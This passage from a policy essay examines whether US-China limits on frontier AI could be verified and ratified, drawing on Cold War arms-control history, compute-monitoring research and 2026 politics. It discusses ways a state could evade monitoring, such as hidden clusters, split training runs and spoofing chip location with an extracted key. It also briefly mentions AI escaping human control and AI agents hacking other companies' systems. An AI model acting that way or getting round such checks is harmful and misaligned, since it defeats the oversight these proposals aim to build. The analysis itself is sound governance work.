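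Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

Anti-satellite weapons are a good test because the rivalry and the negotiators were much the same as in the missile talks. The superpowers discussed a ban in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time, the last in the same years that they were sending inspectors to each other's missile bases. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. Inspectors might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration said that what inspections disclosed could put American military and civilian work in space at unacceptable risk.

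Soviet missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the two used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971, missiles sat in silos, space rockets had grown larger, and analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe give this change much of the credit for SALT I, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

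Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because an outsider could tell a military system from a civilian one only by examining its inner workings, which would reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They conclude that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". This forecast goes beyond their data, which leave out technologies that only enhance other weapons, as AI often does.

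Their forecast also fits some agreements better than others. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to judge what a system was for, whereas a cap on the size of all training runs would apply whatever their purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal report used the same reasoning in 1946, when it proposed making every national uranium mine a violation. Integration would still be a problem under a general cap, because the data centre an inspector visits may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

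Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead, because other states can observe its effects. They acknowledge that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it is little use against an AI system that has escaped human control.

### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide policing these chips into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They measure data centres in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip.

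New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of those chips, and three companies supply the memory. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers at Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest can be traced too, but that about a million chips could stay unaccounted for.

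Whether a satellite could find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its cooling.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers, odd beside so small a building |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single open study, but nobody in the study was trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with deliberate concealment, nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

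Electricity records are of limited help in detecting AI training. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency miners also draw that much power. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

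How much a hidden site matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, a secret site could reach those ceilings in the following times.

| Ceiling on a training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
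|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

A generous ceiling is therefore much easier to police than a strict one, but it allows more dangerous models. The danger at any ceiling also grows as researchers learn to get more from the same number of operations. A treaty would have to lower its ceiling over time to keep the same effect, and each reduction would make it possible to break the limit at smaller hidden sites.

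### What stays hidden

Research on better algorithms leaves far less to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an investigation of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

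A small secret group would face some limits. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so frontier researchers eventually need more chips. There are also probably only tens of thousands of relevant experts, and governments could interview them or reward informers. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Monitoring people will matter less as AI systems take over the research, since a government can copy those systems and run them in secret.

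A government could also split a large training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that wanted to cheat to do this, using groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Daley points out that a finished reasoning model can also gain abilities without a new training run, when its owner gives it more computing power for each problem.

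Negotiators in the MIRV talks could consider a ban on flight tests because the tests were visible. The closest equivalent for AI is the large training run, but it is a less reliable target for a ban.

### Methods on offer

In 2023, Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear verification, stressing quick detection and rules that could change with the technology. Later work has shown that much of the equipment for this does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle provide evidence of compliance on its own.

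| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Some exist; a state may distrust a rival's chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips | Needs development; strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with declared work, and rerun samples of it | Needs development and a computer centre both sides trust |
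| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready; depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready; people may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Ready; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three technical layers are mostly a form of accounting. A data centre declares all the work its chips have done, and inspectors confirm that the declarations are accurate, showing that the chips had too few hours left over for a forbidden training run. Rerunning a sample of the declared work would catch false entries. However, each government would have to let its rival's representatives near valuable code, so the reruns would have to take place on computers that neither side could tamper with.

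Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warned that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought one, a secure processor beside each AI chip, might take less than two years to design and test.

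Koopmanschap and Barten also argued that access for inspectors can replace technology. Inspectors could start at once by counting chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. If doubts remained about what the chips were doing, operators could switch them off while inspectors watched, which would be crude and expensive but would work.

Newer methods often don't address hidden chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going in and out of a declared cluster, but excludes undeclared computing power. Another method locates a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The method fails if someone extracts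 the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from elsewhere.

Governments could try some of this without a treaty. The United States already wants to know where its exported chips go, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export enforcement to test verification tools for later agreements. The risk is that China would first encounter these tools as part of a system for denying it chips.

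Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying an AI agreement with verifying the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could use radiation detectors to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25. They argue that no comparable physical measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous behaviour, but it applies less to one that limits chips or training runs. Inspectors can measure those, although a model trained within the limits may still be dangerous.

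### When better monitoring makes spying easier

Daley argues that improving the monitors could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley's example is a fairly modest treaty that would require the United States and China to tell each other about every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. Even seemingly harmless records could reveal a lot. A rival can infer how reliable a country's computing base is from a log of chip failures, and how fast a laboratory is working from the timing of its reports. AI makes such inferences easier, and the rival could store the records and analyse them again with better systems in later years.

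A government that fears what its data could reveal will hand over less of it. The other side then becomes less sure that the government is complying, and the treaty's opponents there use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the original fear. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises the chance of detecting cheating but reduces how much openness is safe.

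The loop Daley describes is a real danger, but it is not inevitable. Better analysis of satellite photographs helps one side detect cheating without new access to the other's territory. In the test-ban talks, better seismology helped persuade the United States to ask for fewer inspections. Monitoring is most likely to have the effect Daley fears when it depends on data that the inspected country must hand over, as it would under most proposals for AI.

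Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing each instrument to report only on compliance and to let the inspected side confirm what it recorded. Researchers have reduced leaks this way in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Even the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which only had to tell two missiles apart, led to a dispute over its tapes.

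Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether each side is complying. Both governments would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets. China would have reason to hesitate, because the CIA used weapons inspections in Iraq to spy.

### How long a pause could last

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to respond. For a pause in frontier AI, the important figure is breakout time, the time a secret programme would need to overtake a rival that had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how breakout time changes during a pause.

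The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less and less to copy. Both countries then agree to pause for 36 months, but they keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with, so breakout time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and to 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

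As breakout time falls, monitoring has to find violations faster to deter them. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out undetected. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in findings a month, and *w* the breakout time in months. Deterrence requires

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from a pause. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate deters cheating only while breakout time is at least 6.9 months.

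| Cost of monitoring | Breakout time needed | How long the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.4 months | To month 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.9 months | To month 18.9 |
| Double | 13.8 months | Never, since breakout time starts at 12 months |

The model no longer applies at month 31.8, because the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. The agreement does not break down at that point.

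These dates depend on inputs that Gan chose as illustrations, and they change a lot with those inputs. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the baseline agreement lasts only to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts to month 25.5. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's example, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first, after the pause ended, so a government that cared only about getting there first would have less to fear from a breakout.

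The threat to restart also has to be credible. In Gan's main example, a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a race at the start of the pause instead carries an 80 per cent risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a violation, so monitoring deters nobody. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so an agreement can be sustained, but only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

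The model is probably too optimistic, for two reasons. It counts the money that monitoring costs but not the secrets it reveals, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. And in the model, a 32 per cent chance of catching a violation in time can be enough to deter cheating, because it makes cheating not worth the risk. A president who feared losing control of the world's most powerful technology would hardly accept a 68 per cent chance that a violation would succeed.

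The general result, that compute growth shortens breakout time, is more useful than the dates. It implies that an agreement that also limited chip production would last longer. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included such a limit. Parity may make rivals more willing to sign, but in Gan's model a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for the baseline agreement to begin.

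### Impossible, undeveloped or never negotiated

By December 2026, it was possible in principle to verify large training runs in declared data centres. Inspectors could have counted chips, watched the buildings and, if necessary, had the power cut. Large secret sites would have remained a risk, though a smaller one under a high ceiling.

Even in principle, there was almost no way to verify limits on algorithms, small experiments or the uses of finished models. No known instrument could reliably detect them, and informers and spies would offer only partial protection. A lasting ban on superintelligence might require a complete halt to AI progress, which would depend on this weakest kind of monitoring.

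Chip records, network taps and sensors might let inspectors check a training run without learning how it worked, but these tools were undeveloped. They matter because the cruder alternatives either expose secrets or shut down profitable work, which both governments would resist.

But neither government had publicly proposed a limit on AI capability to verify, so missing equipment was not yet what stopped them. The Geneva scientists of 1958 studied how to police a test ban before their governments had agreed to one. Washington and Beijing announced no such study when they set up their AI dialogue in September 2026.

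An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the complete nuclear test ban. Daley thinks that is too slow for AI and proposes short rounds of joint testing. Scientists and companies from both countries could begin these unofficially, before either government has decided what it would sign.

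## Who could commit each country: leaders, legislatures and companies

Neither government had offered a limit on AI for the other to check, so the obstacle may be domestic politics rather than the rivalry between them. Leaders may refuse limits to satisfy companies, voters, legislators or party officials at home. Domestic politics can also stop a leader who sincerely wants a treaty, as happened to Carter with SALT II, so this explanation covers more cases than the claim that leaders use the race as a pretext.

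### A treaty the Senate never voted on

During the Cold War, the two governments controlled the weapons they were negotiating about. Private companies built American missiles, but only for the government and buyers it approved, so Reagan could give up the Pershing II without asking its manufacturer. Specialists at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared American positions. A president then had to win over the armed services, as Kennedy did in 1963 by accepting the Joint Chiefs' safeguards. He also needed the support of two-thirds of the senators who voted, so 34 could defeat a treaty if all 100 voted.

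Carter took office in January 1977 hoping for quick progress on SALT II and deep cuts after it, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). He set aside the limits Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok, calling this "wiping the slate clean". According to a U.S. State Department history, Brezhnev would not simply discard them. Carter and Brezhnev signed a more modest treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later.

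On paper the terms favoured the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 270 missiles and bombers, while American forces were already below the limit. Satellites could have checked compliance. American critics still called the treaty a "sellout", and *Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty* notes that even supporters of arms control had little enthusiasm for it because it limited so little. Nineteen senators signed a letter setting out serious concerns. They made up more than half the number needed to block the treaty, though not all had promised to vote against it.

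On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II. The White House (1980) said he still believed that ratification was in the national interest. Reagan, who was running for president, said the invasion had given Carter a convenient way to avoid defeat. Reagan had an obvious interest in saying so, but according to a press report in the CIA reading room, informal polls of uncommitted senators had pointed to a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

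Both governments promised to keep to SALT II even though the Senate had not approved it. American policy changed only in May 1986, when Reagan announced that SALT limits would no longer guide decisions about strategic forces. A president who wants a limit can therefore observe it for years without the Senate's approval. But the next president can drop the policy without withdrawing from a treaty, and the rival knows this when it decides how much to give up in return.

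### Why hawks find it easier

Nixon and Reagan had built their careers on opposing communism, and both signed major agreements with Moscow. Many political scientists think their reputations helped. Voters know less than their leaders about a foreign rival, so they judge a deal partly by who proposes it. They have more reason to trust a deal from a hawk, because a leader who prefers confrontation would probably sign only a good one, while a dove, who prefers compromise, might sign a bad one.

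Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that half of all possible deals are good for the country. A dove would sign every good deal and half of the bad ones, while a hawk would sign 40 per cent of the good deals and 5 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that a signed deal is good is then

dove: 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25) ≈ 67 per cent

hawk: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.025) ≈ 89 per cent.

Senators who want to be at least 75 per cent sure about a deal would approve the hawk's deals and reject the dove's. But the hawk signs fewer than a quarter of the deals on offer, while the dove signs three-quarters, so a hawk is less likely to negotiate a treaty that the Senate could approve.

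Earlier evidence was mixed on whether hawks face fewer obstacles at home than doves when they seek better relations with an enemy, so Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. They found that hawks do face fewer obstacles. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and senators know more than the public and have their own reasons for voting.

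A hawkish reputation should matter less in a country without competitive elections. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that doves have the advantage there, because they want a deal and do not need to persuade voters. Senior officials may be able to remove an autocrat, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal without relying on the leader's reputation. The most promising pair is therefore a hawk who faces elections and a dove who does not, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Goldfien chose these cases because they differ in most other ways. Both pairs reached agreements, however, so they cannot show how often such pairs fail. Brezhnev was less dovish than Gorbachev, but he still signed the 1972 agreements with Nixon.

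Carter's experience fits the theory, but the war in Afghanistan complicates the comparison with Reagan. The Soviet Union invaded while SALT II was before the Senate and was preparing to leave when the Senate considered the INF Treaty.

On AI, Trump has much of the reputation the theory calls for. He talks constantly about winning the race, so it would be hard to accuse him of not caring who wins. Chinese leaders have seen the value of such a partner before. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists". But a hawk's credibility helps only if the hawk wants an agreement. Trump's friendliness towards Xi could also weaken his credibility, because members of Congress who take a harder line on China might not trust a deal between the two leaders.

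### Companies between the government and the limit

A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrain private companies that sell to the public as well as to governments. The United States would need to ratify the treaty and would probably also need a domestic law to make the companies obey it, and Congress could block either step.

The companies have a lot to lose. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public described a path to more than $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The industry also has political influence. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, according to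 The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He added that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

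Six days later, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI). They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety discussions, but Altman thought the companies could start work without one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

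The suit may fail, but it illustrates a problem that has little to do with China. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its American rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together risk a lawsuit. A law that applied to all of them would remove both risks. Executives' statements in support of slowing down make it harder to argue that the industry is united against limits, though the same executives might still fight a particular law.

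Chinese AI companies also compete for customers and investors, but they are much less able to resist their government. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. Xi does not need to win a contested legislative vote to ratify a treaty. If he wanted a limit on frontier AI, company opposition would probably not stop him, so China's failure to propose one is better evidence of what its leaders want. Kevin Allison argues in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) that the two governments define risk differently and that Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. A government with that priority could regulate chatbots strictly at home without wanting an international cap on what AI can do.

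### Washington's voluntary approach

Trump at first rejected the calls for a slowdown, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September, after weeks of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, he signed a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, use independent auditors and try to keep their systems from hacking others. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding. It mentions possible future laws, and Amodei described it as only "a start".

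The administration had already set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models under an executive order of 2 June. Advocacy organisations complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the process was confidential. A separate White House proposal to Congress would override state AI laws without creating new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

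Trump's language softened in November, but his policy changed little. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Ten days later, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, Business Standard, 2026).

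The public was more worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of Americans feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because people who favour a slowdown may change their minds if China does not slow down too, and they may care more about jobs or electricity bills when they vote.

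Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence had not become law by December 2026. An ordinary bill usually needs a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate, fewer than a treaty needs. But Johnson, who rejected even a moratorium, had great influence as Speaker over which bills reached a vote in the House. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers. The president wanted a limit in the case of SALT II but could not find enough senators to support it. The ratification rules had not yet mattered for AI because the president himself opposed a limit.

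### How to tell the explanations apart

An American refusal to sign fits both explanations. More useful evidence comes from choices a government would make differently if its rival were the obstacle.

| Evidence | If China is the obstacle | If Washington does not want limits | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that cost little in the race | The government makes them law | It refuses them or leaves them voluntary | Audits remained voluntary |
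| A joint limit that both sides could check | The government explores it | It refuses whatever the terms | Neither side had proposed one |
| Public reasons for refusing | They depend on China | They would hold without China | Trump and his advisers gave both kinds |
| Private records | Officials worry about cheating or losing ground | Officials worry about profits, donors or ideology | Mostly secret |

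Rules that would barely slow companies in the race are the best test so far. Independent audits need not slow a company much, and the largest American companies had already accepted them. If concern about China were all that held the government back, it could have made the audits compulsory. The administration's preference for voluntary rules therefore supports the domestic explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because officials may sincerely believe that compulsory audits would lead to stricter rules that did slow the companies down.

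The administration has also been willing to restrict an American developer, so fear of falling behind China evidently did not rule out all such measures. Boak reports that the administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and that the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk.

Some reasons for opposing a slowdown were purely domestic. After an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could end the world, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and others said Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that Republicans considered hostile to the industry. Coxon denied it (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). The same weekend, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. If he believes that, he has no reason to want a limit on AI,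 even one that China would keep.

Trump also decided against limits before hearing what Xi might offer. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that he said on the morning of their September summit that he expected no moves towards guardrails. That looks like a lack of interest rather than a failed attempt to agree. But Xi had not publicly proposed a cap, so Trump did not turn down a specific offer that the United States could have checked.

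Even such a refusal would need careful interpretation, because a government may reject a verifiable limit either to beat its rival, as Nixon and Kissinger did with MIRVs, or to protect its companies. Historians could tell the two motives apart in the MIRV case only after reading the internal records.

### When fear of China is the domestic politics

Defenders of the race explanation can reply that domestic opposition and rivalry are hardly separate explanations, because fear of China creates much of the opposition. SALT II supports this reply. The critics who called the treaty a sellout feared that the Soviet Union would come out ahead, so the obstacle in the Senate was partly the rivalry itself. Johnson gave a similar reason for rejecting a moratorium on AI. Even when a company cites China only to protect its profits, the argument persuades legislators because they sincerely fear China.

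This is a good reply, so evidence of lobbying alone does not refute the race explanation. But fear of China does not explain which policies Washington chooses. Jensen Huang had an outsized influence on the White House's approach to China and AI until he left Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips to China. In November, a scandal over alleged espionage involving Nvidia encouraged members of Congress who wanted stricter export controls, and the Commerce Department tightened the controls amid the criticism. A government guided mainly by the race would not have needed a scandal to tighten them.

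Opposition based on fear should also weaken when an agreement addresses that fear. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs distrusted Moscow as much as anyone did, but they supported a test ban that the United States could monitor and leave. Researchers could test for the same effect on AI with a survey experiment like those of Mattes and Weeks. They could ask one group of voters or congressional staff about a limit on American companies alone, and another group about the same limit with China also bound and inspectors checking compliance. If support were much higher in the second group, fear of China would explain much of the opposition. If support were about the same in both groups, the opposition would probably have other causes.
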